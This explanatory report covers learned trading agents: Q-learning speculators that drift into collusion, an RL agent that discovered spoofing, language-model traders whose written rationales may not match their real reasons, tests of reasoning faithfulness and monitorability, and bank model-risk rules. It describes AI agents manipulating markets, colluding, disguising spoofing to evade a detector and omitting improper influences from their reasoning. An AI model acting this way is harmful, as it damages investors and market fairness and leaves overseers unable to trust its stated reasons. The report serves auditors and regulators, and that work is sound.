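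Each speculator uses tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate Q-value for every combination of state and action instead of calculating it with a neural network. The state consists of last period's price, last period's asset value and this period's asset value. With 31 possible prices and ten possible values, there are 31 × 10 × 10 = 3,100 states. The action is one of 15 order sizes, so the table holds 46,500 Q-values.

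After each period, the agent updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The bracketed term is the same target that Nasdaq's network learns from. Here γ is 0.95, and α, which sets how far each experience moves the entry, is 0.01. If the stored value is 1,080 and the latest target is 980, the new value is 1,079, and the other 46,499 entries don't change.

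The agents choose their orders at random at first, but the share of random choices gradually falls towards zero as they increasingly choose the order with the highest Q-value. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and stopped a session only when neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods. Reaching that point took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

The agents exchange no messages, and nothing in the state identifies a rival. The only trace an agent has of another speculator is the effect of that speculator's orders on the price.

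### Holding back under the threat of punishment

Dou and colleagues found two ways in which such agents learn to limit their trading. One depends on last period's price being a good signal of how much the speculators traded. In the example, if the price rose by 6 when the asset was worth 12 more than usual, the speculators bought 6 units in total. If it rose by 7.5, at least one of them bought more than its cartel share.

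The agents learned to place small orders after a moderate price move and large orders after a strong one. A speculator that cheats therefore gains for one period and then faces a more aggressive rival. Economists had described this kind of strategy in the 1980s, for firms that can see the market price but not each other's output. They call the aggressive phase punishment and assume that the firms understand what it is for. The agents get there by trial and error:

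1. While both agents trade at random, large orders earn the most, so their Q-values rise.
2. As random trading fades, both agents place large orders and compete away the extra profit. The Q-values of large orders slowly fall.
3. In states that follow a moderate price move, those values eventually drop below the values of small orders. Both agents then trade less, which keeps price moves moderate and brings the same kind of state back. Profits are now higher, so the Q-values of small orders keep rising.
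4. In states that follow a strong price move, large orders still have the highest Q-values, so the agents go on placing them there.

Sustaining collusion through punishment requires a market with little noise and many information-insensitive investors. If noise traders move the price a lot, it no longer shows what the speculators did. If there are few information-insensitive investors, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's true value from the orders it receives. The speculators then have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so noise again dominates the price. Dou and colleagues prove that in either case, even perfectly rational traders could not sustain this kind of collusion.

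### Holding back by mistake

The agents colluded in those conditions too, but for a different reason. Suppose noise pushes the price in the example up or down by 6 cents with equal probability, while the rival buys 3 units. An order for 4 units earns either −4 or 44 cents, an average of 20. An order for 3 earns either 0 or 36, an average of 18. The larger order earns more on average, but its results vary more.

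A run of bad luck can make an agent give up the larger order before correcting its estimate, just as the agent with one block of shares stopped waiting. A run of good luck has no lasting effect, because the agent keeps using an order that looks good and the estimate comes back down. Agents give up large orders more often than small ones because noise affects the profits on large orders more.

One agent with this bias would lose money, but when both have it, each benefits from the other's caution, and their profits rise above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the punishment strategy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* explains that a market can produce sensible prices from naive traders if their errors are independent and cancel out, but agents with similar training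 may make the same errors.

The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the market:

| | Punishment after a price signal | Shared learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | Much noise, or few such investors |
| More noise | Weakens it | Strengthens it |
| More weight on future rewards | Strengthens it | Has little effect |
| More speculators | Weakens it, from four upwards | Weakens it |

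The score is therefore high at both ends of the noise range and lower in the middle. With many information-insensitive investors, punishment strategies prevailed when the typical noise order was below about 3 units, and the learning bias prevailed when it was above about 20. By the study's formulas, a speculator's order averages a little over 100 units, so collusion through punishment needed a market with very little noise.

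In both main experiments, each speculator earned about 54 per period. The formulas give a profit of about 49 under competition and 55 under a cartel. With little noise, all of the speculators' profit came from the information-insensitive investors, who lost 108. With a lot of noise, these investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Under either mechanism, more collusion left prices further from the asset's true value and made the market less liquid, meaning that orders moved the price more.

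### Forcing a deviation

Dou and colleagues couldn't identify collusion from profits alone, so they used a test that Calvano and colleagues had applied to pricing programs. Once training had settled, they forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for a single period and watched what happened.

The intervention distinguishes the two mechanisms because the agents responded differently in each market. In the low-noise market, the deviating agent earned more than usual when it deviated, and its rival earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The response was much weaker in the period after that. In the high-noise market, the deviation was just as profitable at the time, but the rival didn't react and the deviating agent immediately returned to its old order size.

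The deviating agent joined in its own punishment because both agents respond to the price, which doesn't show who moved it. In a related test, no agent deviated, but Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order. On average, the agents didn't respond when this order was about 0.25% of a typical speculator's order, but they responded by similar amounts when it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, as if the price had crossed a threshold. Agents that follow such a strategy will sometimes start a burst of aggressive trading even though no agent has deviated.

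These responses closely match the theoretical punishment strategy, partly because Dou and colleagues chose the theory's threshold, probability and length of punishment to fit the simulations. A separate experiment is more convincing, in which they removed last period's price from the state and retrained the agents in the low-noise market. The punishment disappeared and the collusion score fell to zero.

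### Why one agent's table doesn't reveal the collusion

The agents are about as transparent as a learned system can be. An auditor could print an agent's table of Q-values, look up any state and see that the agent chose its order because that order had the highest Q-value. The auditor would not need a surrogate model or feature attribution.

A careful auditor might notice that the agent trades more after a strong price move, but this could have innocent explanations, such as trend-following. To recognise it as punishment, the auditor would need to know that the rival's orders caused the move, that the rival uses a similar rule, and that the response makes cheating unprofitable. The table contains none of this information. It also doesn't show that the agent's usual order is smaller than a competitive one, because the competitive size depends on how many speculators there are and how strongly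 orders move the price.

The learning bias is even harder to see. The table would show a low Q-value for a large order, just as it would if large orders really were unprofitable. To find out that the value is wrong, an auditor would have to place the large order many times against the other agents and average the results. The table has no record of the bad luck that produced the value, because each update overwrote the previous number.

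Nasdaq's timer is hard to explain partly because its network is large, whereas explaining collusion requires information about the other agent and the history of training. A rule requiring every firm to use a readable model would not provide that information. Two firms could each describe their own agent honestly and completely without mentioning collusion.

The forced-deviation test requires less understanding of the agents but more access to them. The tester has to run all the agents together in a copy of the market and control one agent's orders. A single firm normally can't do this because it doesn't have its competitors' agents.

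### How far the result carries over to real markets

Table-based Q-learning is an old and simple method, and real trading firms would probably use something stronger. In earlier research, a stronger algorithm sometimes disrupted collusion. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a pricing experiment in which a deep Q-network exploited a slower Q-learning agent instead of colluding with it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) similarly reports that two patient language-model agents reached lasting collusion in a pricing game after 195 rounds on average, but that no lasting collusion emerged when one of them faced a Q-learning agent.

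In a March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues acknowledged that using identical algorithms helps both kinds of collusion, though they didn't consider it necessary. They also thought a speculator was unlikely to adopt a better algorithm, since its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This argument is weak, because speculators face the same dilemma in choosing an algorithm as in choosing how much to trade. In the example, a cartel member that moves first earns 20.25 instead of 18, and a firm that expected its rivals to upgrade anyway would have little reason to wait. They argue more persuasively that firms may end up with similar agents without planning to, because they build on the same underlying models or buy from the same supplier.

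More recent evidence shows that collusion isn't limited to simple algorithms. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained pairs of execution agents with PPO and a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences. Each agent had to sell 100 shares over ten periods, and both agents' sales pushed the price down. An agent could get a better price by selling before the other, but if both rushed, both got worse prices. Each agent could see past prices and its own trades, but not the other's trades.

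In all ten runs, both agents had lower costs than in the competitive equilibrium, though not as low as if both had sold at an even pace. Koulouris and Campajola then trained a fresh agent against a fixed copy of the usual selling schedule to find a profitable way to deviate. They forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that deviation. From the second period to the fifth, the other agent sold more than usual, which lowered the price while the deviating agent still had shares to sell. In every run, the deviating agent lost more from this than it had gained by deviating.

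An agent might sell faster because that is the best response to a lower price. Koulouris and Campajola checked this and found that the responding agent had more profitable plans that would have hurt the other agent less. They take this as evidence that the response is punitive, but the agent may instead have had too little practice in such states to find the best plan.

The length of training raises a more serious objection. Yang (2025), in a discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether traders train for so long, have enough observations, and face market conditions that stay the same for long enough. If each period lasted one second of the US trading day, 20 million periods would take more than three years and 50 billion would take about 8,500. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train agents in simulated markets before using them, so the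 learning doesn't have to happen live.

Training can also be much shorter. Koulouris and Campajola used 400,000 periods per run, a fiftieth of the shortest runs in the earlier study. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) attributes Q-learning's slowness to its separate estimate for every state and action, and proposes algorithms that use the similarity between neighbouring actions. It also cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose gradually, over about two years, after pricing algorithms became widespread. That is a real market, but one with far fewer participants and much less noise than a stock exchange.

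The reply about simulators is incomplete, though, because the agents that colluded in both trading studies had learned together. A firm that trains an agent in its own simulator has to guess how its competitors' agents behave, and an agent that learned to trade less aggressively against a simulated partner might not do so against an unfamiliar one. Testing agents from separate training runs against each other would show whether they still collude when they first trade together.

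Both markets are also very simple. Dou and colleagues model two to nine speculators, who know the asset's value exactly and face the same conditions in every period. Koulouris and Campajola set random price movements almost to zero to see the responses clearly. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) models 100 agents, and notes that studies of collusion in financial markets usually model fewer than ten, and often only two to four. Dou and colleagues did vary many of their assumptions, and found that their results held when the market maker also used Q-learning. They present the work as a proof of concept, and it is best read that way, because it shows that independent agents can learn to collude in a securities market but can't show how often they do. They mention Nasdaq's order timer as a sign that RL is spreading, but that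 agent has no other agents to collude with.

### Does a learning bias count as collusion?

In the column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion". He argued that to collude is to have a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, requiring that the agents earn more than they would under competition and that each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Both mechanisms meet this definition. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the learning bias might not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' terminology, but argue that it does much the same harm to prices and other investors.

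The word "collusion" fits the punishment strategy better than the learning bias, because each agent's restraint depends on the other's. With the learning bias, the agents make the same mistake without responding to each other. A firm that noticed the mistake could correct its own agent and profit immediately, and a supervisor could encourage this by publishing the finding. Publishing wouldn't help against the punishment strategy, since a firm that traded more aggressively would lose its gain in the next period.

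The remedies can also conflict. In the experiment, removing the agents' access to past prices ended the collusion that relied on punishment, so a regulator might consider limiting what trading agents can remember. But Dou and colleagues warn that limits on memory or complexity could make the learning bias worse.

### An agent that learned to spoof

An agent can also learn prohibited conduct, such as spoofing, on its own. Spoofing means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. US authorities treat it as a serious offence. In 2020, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, resolved 16 spoofing cases, including one with a record $920 million settlement.

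Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, put an RL agent into a simulated stock market with about 1,000 other traders and rewarded it for profit, less a small charge for each message to the exchange. The agent was not rewarded for spoofing itself, but it found that spoofing was the most profitable strategy. Byrd had already shown with a hand-written spoofing program that the traders who lost from spoofing in this market were fast traders who predict prices from the order book. Traders who ignored the book did slightly better than they had without the spoofer, probably because the fast traders had been profiting at their expense.

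The agent's discovery of spoofing is less surprising given that Byrd checked before training that the available actions could make money both honestly and by spoofing. An agent with only a few possible actions will probably find a profitable manipulation if those actions allow one. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding profit doesn't discourage manipulation, but it doesn't show how easily an agent would find a manipulative strategy among the far larger range of orders possible on a real exchange.

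Spoofing is hard to forbid in code because each order is legal by itself and only the sequence gives it away. Byrd therefore trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from 20 actions in a row and used its output, between 0 and 1, to reduce the agent's reward:

adjusted reward = reward × (1 − spoofing score)

A profit of $100 with a score of 0.9 then counts as only $10. Byrd also tried a version that made suspicious actions less likely when the agent chose what to do. That agent avoided spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one than spoofing would have earned.

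The method is only as good as the detector, which learned from a single hand-written spoofing program. An agent trained to lower its score could switch to a form of manipulation that the detector doesn't recognise. Byrd cites work by Wang and colleagues in which one network learned to disguise spoofing as market making while another learned to detect it. A firm that trains an agent with one detector should therefore test it with a different one.

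This behaviour is visible in a single agent, unlike the speculators' collusion. The agent's state consists of at most seven yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it owns shares or has orders outstanding, so there are at most 128 possible states. An auditor could read the whole policy and trace the sequence of actions it produces. A neural network with hundreds of inputs would be much harder to read, but the auditor could still run it alone in a simulated market and examine its orders.

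### Liability without agreement or intent

Both kinds of conduct expose a gap in the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against collusion, also applies to financial markets. But Dou and colleagues argue that learned collusion falls outside existing enforcement, which looks for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent. Their agents collude without either, so a search of the firms' emails would find no evidence of it.

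US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with "the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading does not qualify. Byrd concludes that a firm whose agent accidentally learned to spoof may not have broken this rule. The programmer intended only to make a profit, and the agent has Q-values but nothing a court would readily recognise as intent.

If a firm's own monitoring flagged its agent as a likely spoofer and the firm left it running, the firm's legal position would probably change, because a prosecutor could then point to a decision by a person. But a rule that depends on knowledge gives firms a reason not to test their agents for manipulation, since a firm that tests and finds something has more to explain later than one that never tests.

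One response is to judge the conduct directly, without asking what anyone intended. Koulouris and Campajola build on the economist Joseph Harrington's account of collusion, which centres on strategies that reward cooperation and punish departures from it. Investigators can look for such a strategy with a forced-deviation test. They can test for learned spoofing in a comparable way because a frozen policy, unlike a human trader, can be rerun. An investigator could start the policy from the same state a thousand times, count how often it cancels its orders, and check whether its profit disappears when other traders can't see those orders.

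A conduct test would miss the learning bias, which involves no punishment. It could also penalise a firm for a pattern that depended as much on its competitors' agents as on its own. The result would depend on the simulated market used, so a firm could argue that its agent had behaved differently on the real exchange, where there was more noise.

Supervisors could instead judge the firm's controls. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, argue that existing safeguards are inadequate for trading systems that can manipulate markets or collude without human intent. They propose rules that vary with the risk of each use and apply throughout a system's life, with some duties before it starts trading and others afterwards. Byrd likewise recommends agreed best practices for avoiding accidental spoofing. Under such rules, a supervisor could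 ask whether the firm had tested for manipulation, what it found and what it changed, and the firm could answer from its records even if nobody could explain the agent.

Duties on individual firms work better against spoofing than against collusion. A firm can test its own agent for spoofing before using it, but to test for collusion it would also need its competitors' agents. Sharing them would create the kind of contact between competitors that competition law exists to prevent. A supervisor could avoid this by collecting frozen copies of several firms' agents and running the forced-deviation tests itself, provided that its simulated market was realistic enough to give meaningful results.

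## Language-model traders that state their reasons

A trading agent can also be a language model, a neural network that generates text piece by piece. It can read news and company accounts as well as prices, and write out its reasoning before it names a trade. An auditor then has a plain-English reason for every decision, without needing a surrogate model or Shapley values.

The network generates its reasoning before the trade, and the reasoning becomes part of its input, so the text can influence the trade, unlike a post-hoc explanation, which is produced afterwards. But the input still includes the news and prices, and the network can base the trade directly on those, regardless of what it has written. Whether it does depends partly on what training rewards.

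### When only the profit counts

*FLAG-Trader* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as a trading agent's policy network and trains it with RL. The agent can therefore process text, but rewarding it for trading results does nothing to make its stated reasons accurate.

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this problem and also shows it clearly. It trained a language model to pick Chinese shares. Each day the model receives about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of news, market data and commentary, and one of 15 investment styles to follow. It writes its reasoning and then names its shares. The basic reward, r, is the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus the return of a Chinese share index.

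The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no critic. The model writes eight answers to the same input, and the program compares them with each other:

advantage = (answer's reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, including the reasoning. Suppose the model buys a share because that share kept rising during training, but explains the purchase with a paragraph about a new factory. If the share rises again, training reinforces both the purchase and the irrelevant paragraph. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward based only on profit leads the model to memorise past winners and invent justifications for them.

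### Adding the reasoning to the reward

Their remedy is a second language model that acts as a judge. It scores whether the news supports the reasoning, whether the trade follows from the reasoning, and whether the trade fits the news. The average of the three scores, s, lies between 0 and 1. One version of the reward simply adds 2s to r. The other multiplies:

- r × (0.5 + s) if the portfolio beat the index
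- r × (2 − s) if it didn't.

A gain of 4 points counts as 5.6 if s is 0.9 and as 2.4 if s is 0.1. A loss of 4 points counts as −4.4 if s is 0.9 and as −7.6 if s is 0.1.

This reward covers the reasoning, but the judge measures whether the news, the reasoning and the trade agree, not whether the reasoning led to the trade. A model could habitually pick the same share, write a case for it that fits the day's news, and score well on all three counts. Because s depends only on the news, the reasoning and the trade, a lucky trade also gets the same s as an unlucky one with the same text. Sun and colleagues nevertheless expect lucky trades to get a low s, on the grounds that no sound rationale could support them.

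The formula also has the side effect of favouring gambling whenever s is above 0.75. For example, a share that is equally likely to beat the index by 4 points or trail it by 4 has an average return of zero relative to the index, but with a perfect s the reward is +6 or −4, an average of +1. *Alpha-R1* (2025), which also mixes portfolio results with a judge's score, states that its judge does not verify whether the reasoning is faithful.

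### Rewarding the look of an argument

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model to write an investment report ending with one of five ratings, from strong sell to strong buy. They rewarded the report's structure, its evidence and the rating. For evidence, each bullet point earns up to 0.4 for an opinion of suitable length, 0.35 for containing a quotation and 0.25 for naming a source. The printed formula identifies quotations and sources by their formatting and doesn't check them against the input, so an invented quotation in italics would earn the full 0.35.

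The model also learned from sample reports. To make them, Xiao and colleagues first asked OpenAI models for recommendations. Because those models don't reveal their full reasoning, a second model worked out what steps could have led to each recommendation, and a third expanded the steps into a report. The trained model therefore learned to reason from justifications of decisions that another model had already made. This doesn't prove that its own reasons are false.

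It is unclear what the rating reward measures. Xiao and colleagues say the correct ratings are based on future returns, but their printed procedure calculates past returns by comparing the current average price with earlier ones. If the code did the same, the model was rewarded for recognising a trend that was largely visible in its input. The stated aim was also to penalise a wrong buy more than a wrong sell, but the printed penalties do the opposite. As with Nasdaq's reward formula, a reviewer would need the code to settle either point.

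### Had the model already seen the test period?

Xiao and colleagues tested their model on June to August 2024 and report a return of 8.08% on Nvidia shares. The Sharpe ratio for this result is 1.88 in the text and 2.72 in the table. They excluded those months from training, but their data run from January 2024 to May 2025, so they also trained the model on data from after the test period. Their base model, Qwen3, came out in April 2025, and its original training data may already have included text about the summer of 2024.

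This kind of memory affects the explanations as well as the profits. A model trained on text about Nvidia's later success might rate the share a strong buy and write two pages about demand for the company's chips. The report could be accurate and well argued but omit the real reason for the rating.

*Trade-R1* has a cleaner test. It also starts from a Qwen3 model, but Sun and colleagues trained it on data from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested it on the next four months. Four months is a short test period, though, and one of their two measures of reasoning quality is the judge's score, which training had directly raised.

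*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 papers on language-model traders, including *FLAG-Trader*. Of the 16 papers where the model's memory of the test period was a relevant concern, 11 reported nothing about it and none dealt with it adequately. Giving the model only news from before each trade doesn't help if later events are already in its weights. Asking the model what happened doesn't help either, because a model can be influenced by an event it fails to recall when asked.

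The profits are also in doubt. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of one well-known system in which trading costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. *SOTA* (2026) cites a benchmark on which most language-model agents struggled to beat buying shares and holding them.

These are research systems, and most of their results come from historical or simulated trading, though one system in the review, TiMi, has live results. The studies can't show which systems firms use to trade their own money. Nasdaq's live timer produces no text, and few firms in the Bank of England's survey expected AI agents to execute trades. One obstacle is that language models respond slowly, which led Xiao and colleagues to rule out high-frequency trading and aim for holding periods of about a week.

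### Testing whether a stated reason mattered

A stated reason is faithful if it affected the decision. A reason can be true and sensible without being faithful, so reading it more carefully won't show whether it affected the decision. The standard test is to change an input and see whether the decision and the stated reason change together.

Suppose a model buys a share and cites strong earnings. A tester replaces the earnings report with a weak one and runs the model again:

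| Result after the change | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| It stops buying and cites weak earnings | The earnings mattered, as stated |
| It stops buying but doesn't mention earnings | The earnings mattered, but the new rationale omits them |
| It still buys and still cites strong earnings | The rationale doesn't reflect the report it cites |
| It still buys and gives another reason | The earnings weren't necessary, and may have been an excuse |

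One run with each report isn't enough, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the model buys in 70 of 100 runs with the strong report and 40 of 100 with the weak one, the difference is over four times its standard error.

Researchers usually plant a hint instead, because they then know exactly what changed. *CRoS* (2026) describes a typical test. The testers take questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. They then count how often its reasoning mentions the hint's influence. If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint's influence in 28 of those cases, the score is 70%.

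### Results for reasoning models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models, which produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. All were open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download them, or so the study classes them. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, scored 89.9% and the worst, Seed-1.6-Flash, 39.7%. Larger models weren't reliably better. The kind of hint made a big difference:

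| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The two least acknowledged influences have close equivalents in trading. An agent that can see its earlier view of a share may stick to it, and one that reads analysts' ratings, as *Trading-R1* does, may defer to them. The percentages come from exam questions, so they may not carry over to trading.

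The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. A different way of judging the same answers gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the new test but 39% in an earlier study, and Young attributes the difference partly to the new test's more explicit hints. The earlier study found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these figures describes the newest closed models.

In a rough keyword count, the acknowledgement appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A firm that kept only the final answers in its records would lose most of the acknowledgements.

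### Tests on financial decisions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help people and programs predict what the models will do in new cases. It also gives an exception that a lender would recognise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason, without mentioning race or marital status. When the testers changed the person from white and never married to Black and divorced, but kept the same occupation, the prediction reversed.

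A model's statement of what would change its decision needs to be tested by making that change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds such statements unreliable. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) examined them in systems that sort money-laundering alerts. With retrieved evidence alone, the flip rate, which reflects how often the named change would reverse the decision, was 0.41. Adding automatic checks of the named changes raised it to 0.58. A second score, for whether the rationale responds properly when a key piece of evidence is removed, rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The checks helped, but many of the explanations still failed.

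Evidence on trading itself is weaker. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language models' written plans predicted their orders in a simulated market, and took this as a sign that the reasoning drives the trades. But if a model chose its trade first and then wrote a plan to match, the plan would also predict the order. Changing the plan and rerunning the model would show whether the plan affects the trade.

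### What an auditor gets from a written rationale

A rationale is useful even if it isn't fully faithful, because it is a searchable record. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which tests models on live markets, tags reasoning by whether it refers to holdings, prices or news. An auditor could use similar tags to find every trade whose rationale mentions a particular rumour, then check who supplied it.

An auditor can find some errors by checking the model's stated reasons for quotations that don't appear in any source, figures that don't match the accounts, and arguments for selling that end in a purchase. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) identifies a subtler error, in which a model strongly favours two shares that move together and justifies each separately. Each rationale may be sound, but an auditor who compares them can see that the model has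 overlooked how much risk the two positions share. A written plan to place orders and then cancel them would be a strong lead in a spoofing case, because it would suggest intent.

A rationale that a model writes after a trade is much weaker evidence. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, warns that a language model summarising past trades may invent a strategy to explain a random failure. It recommends linking each explanation to tamper-proof logs that an auditor can replay. Replay shows that the model produced the text and the trade order from the logged inputs, but not that the text caused the order.

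The case for monitoring a model's stated reasoning depends on the difference between faithfulness and monitorability, which is whether a reader can detect a behaviour from the text. A rationale might be unfaithful, misstating how much weight the model gave to earnings, and still reveal that the model used confidential information. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that each property needs its own evidence.

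Monitoring a model's written reasoning should work best when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases, but also that models often continue reasoning after their answer is fixed. Trading decisions may not require written reasoning. *FinSMART* (2026) cites studies in which reasoning did not make models more accurate at judging the tone of financial news. A firm can test its own agent by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the trade immediately. If the trades rarely change, the omitted reasoning had little effect on them.

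If a model's stated reasons never admit an improper influence, how much that proves depends on how often the model omits such influences and whether the omissions are independent. Suppose an improper influence affected ten trades, and the model admits such influences 70% of the time. If the omissions were independent, the chance of finding no admission would be about six in a million. But one of Young's models acknowledged its supposed earlier answer only 13.9% of the time, and at that rate the chance would be 22%. If a model never mentions a certain influence, checking its stated reasons for more trades won't reveal it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites earlier work that also concluded that monitoring can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

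A firm that buys its model from a supplier may not know how training shaped the model's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that monitoring depends on and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. If the developer used a judge to train the reasoning, as in *Trade-R1*, the firm should use a different judge to monitor it, as with Byrd's spoofing detector.

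## Bank rules that require models to be understood

Surrogate models, feature attribution and written rationales each give an incomplete account of a learned trading agent. A bank may still be able to use such an agent, depending partly on what its supervisor expects of model risk management. Model risk management is the set of procedures a financial firm uses to validate, approve, monitor and limit its models. Validation means checking that a model works and suits its purpose, normally before the bank relies on it.

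### What validators check

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the US approach in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. Protiviti (2026), a consulting firm, lists its three core elements of validation as conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Take a model that predicts that 2% of a group of 10,000 borrowers will default:

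- Conceptual soundness concerns the design. Validators ask whether income and debt are sensible predictors of default, and whether the data suit the purpose.
- Ongoing monitoring concerns what changes after approval, such as whether new borrowers still resemble those in the original data.
- Outcomes analysis compares predictions with results. If 400 borrowers default instead of about 200, the model may be wrong or the economy may have changed.

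US supervisors also look for effective challenge, which is critical review by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its own principles, SS1/23, in May 2023. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, compared them with guidelines from four other countries. Like the others, SS1/23 covers governance, development, validation and monitoring. It also expects a bank to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users. Most of the guidelines only imply that a model should be explainable, but the PRA mentions explainability directly. It defines explainability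 as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and treats a lack of it as one thing that makes a model complex.

### What changed in the United States in 2026

SR 11-7 is no longer in force. The Federal Reserve announced its replacement, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026 in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation. But it sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. They can still act against legal violations and against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

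On conceptual soundness, the agencies accept that examining a model's theory may be less practical than other checks, such as "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A validator can therefore follow the guidance without being able to explain why a learned model's parameters have the values they do.

The guidance applies to AI models other than generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has noted that this coverage is narrow and asked whether existing AI guidance is "fit for the future". In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to the banks it supervises, the agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

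It is unclear whether the guidance covers an RL execution agent, because the agencies don't define "agentic". Such an agent isn't generative in the usual sense, since it produces orders, not text. If "agentic" means software that plans and carries out varied tasks, often with a language model, an execution agent doesn't qualify and the guidance applies. But a bank could argue that the agent is agentic, and so outside the guidance, because it places orders without human approval.

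The agencies define a model as something that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A Q-network clearly does this, but a PPO actor doesn't, and the bank can discard the critic, which does produce estimates, once training ends. It would be strange for two agents that do the same job to fall under different guidance because of their training method, so a sensible supervisor would probably include both.

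In November 2026, the OCC addressed part of the gap by announcing a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general. The OCC (2026) lists market activities among the uses that the framework covers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, and that existing guidance continues to govern non-generative models. This makes it more likely that SR 26-2 applies to an ordinary execution agent, though it doesn't settle what "agentic" means.

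The framework creates no new requirements, but it shows what examiners may ask. They are to judge a system mainly by what would happen if it failed, rather than by how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists other considerations, including whether a bank keeps enough records to reconstruct important actions and has procedures for suspending a system. US regulators had already been asking banks what limits their AI agents had, whether the banks could audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times.

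### Validating an execution agent

Suppose a bank uses an RL agent to sell clients' shares. The agent decides every few seconds whether to sell or wait. The bank trained it in a simulator and retrains it every month.

To show conceptual soundness, the bank can document and defend the inputs, possible actions, reward, training method and simulator, because its staff chose them. A validator who recalculated the reward by hand would catch an error like the wrong sign in Nasdaq's white paper. But nobody chose the policy, so the bank also needs evidence about how it turned out. In the broker game, a sound design still produced a poor policy. The bank could compare the agent with simple selling rules, retrain it with different seeds, and test it in states where the right action is obvious, such as when the deadline is seconds away. These tests would fit the alternatives that SR 26-2 allows.

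Outcomes analysis is harder when a model's output is an action rather than a prediction. A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with the number of borrowers who defaulted, but if a trading agent waited at 10:31, the bank will never see what selling then would have cost.

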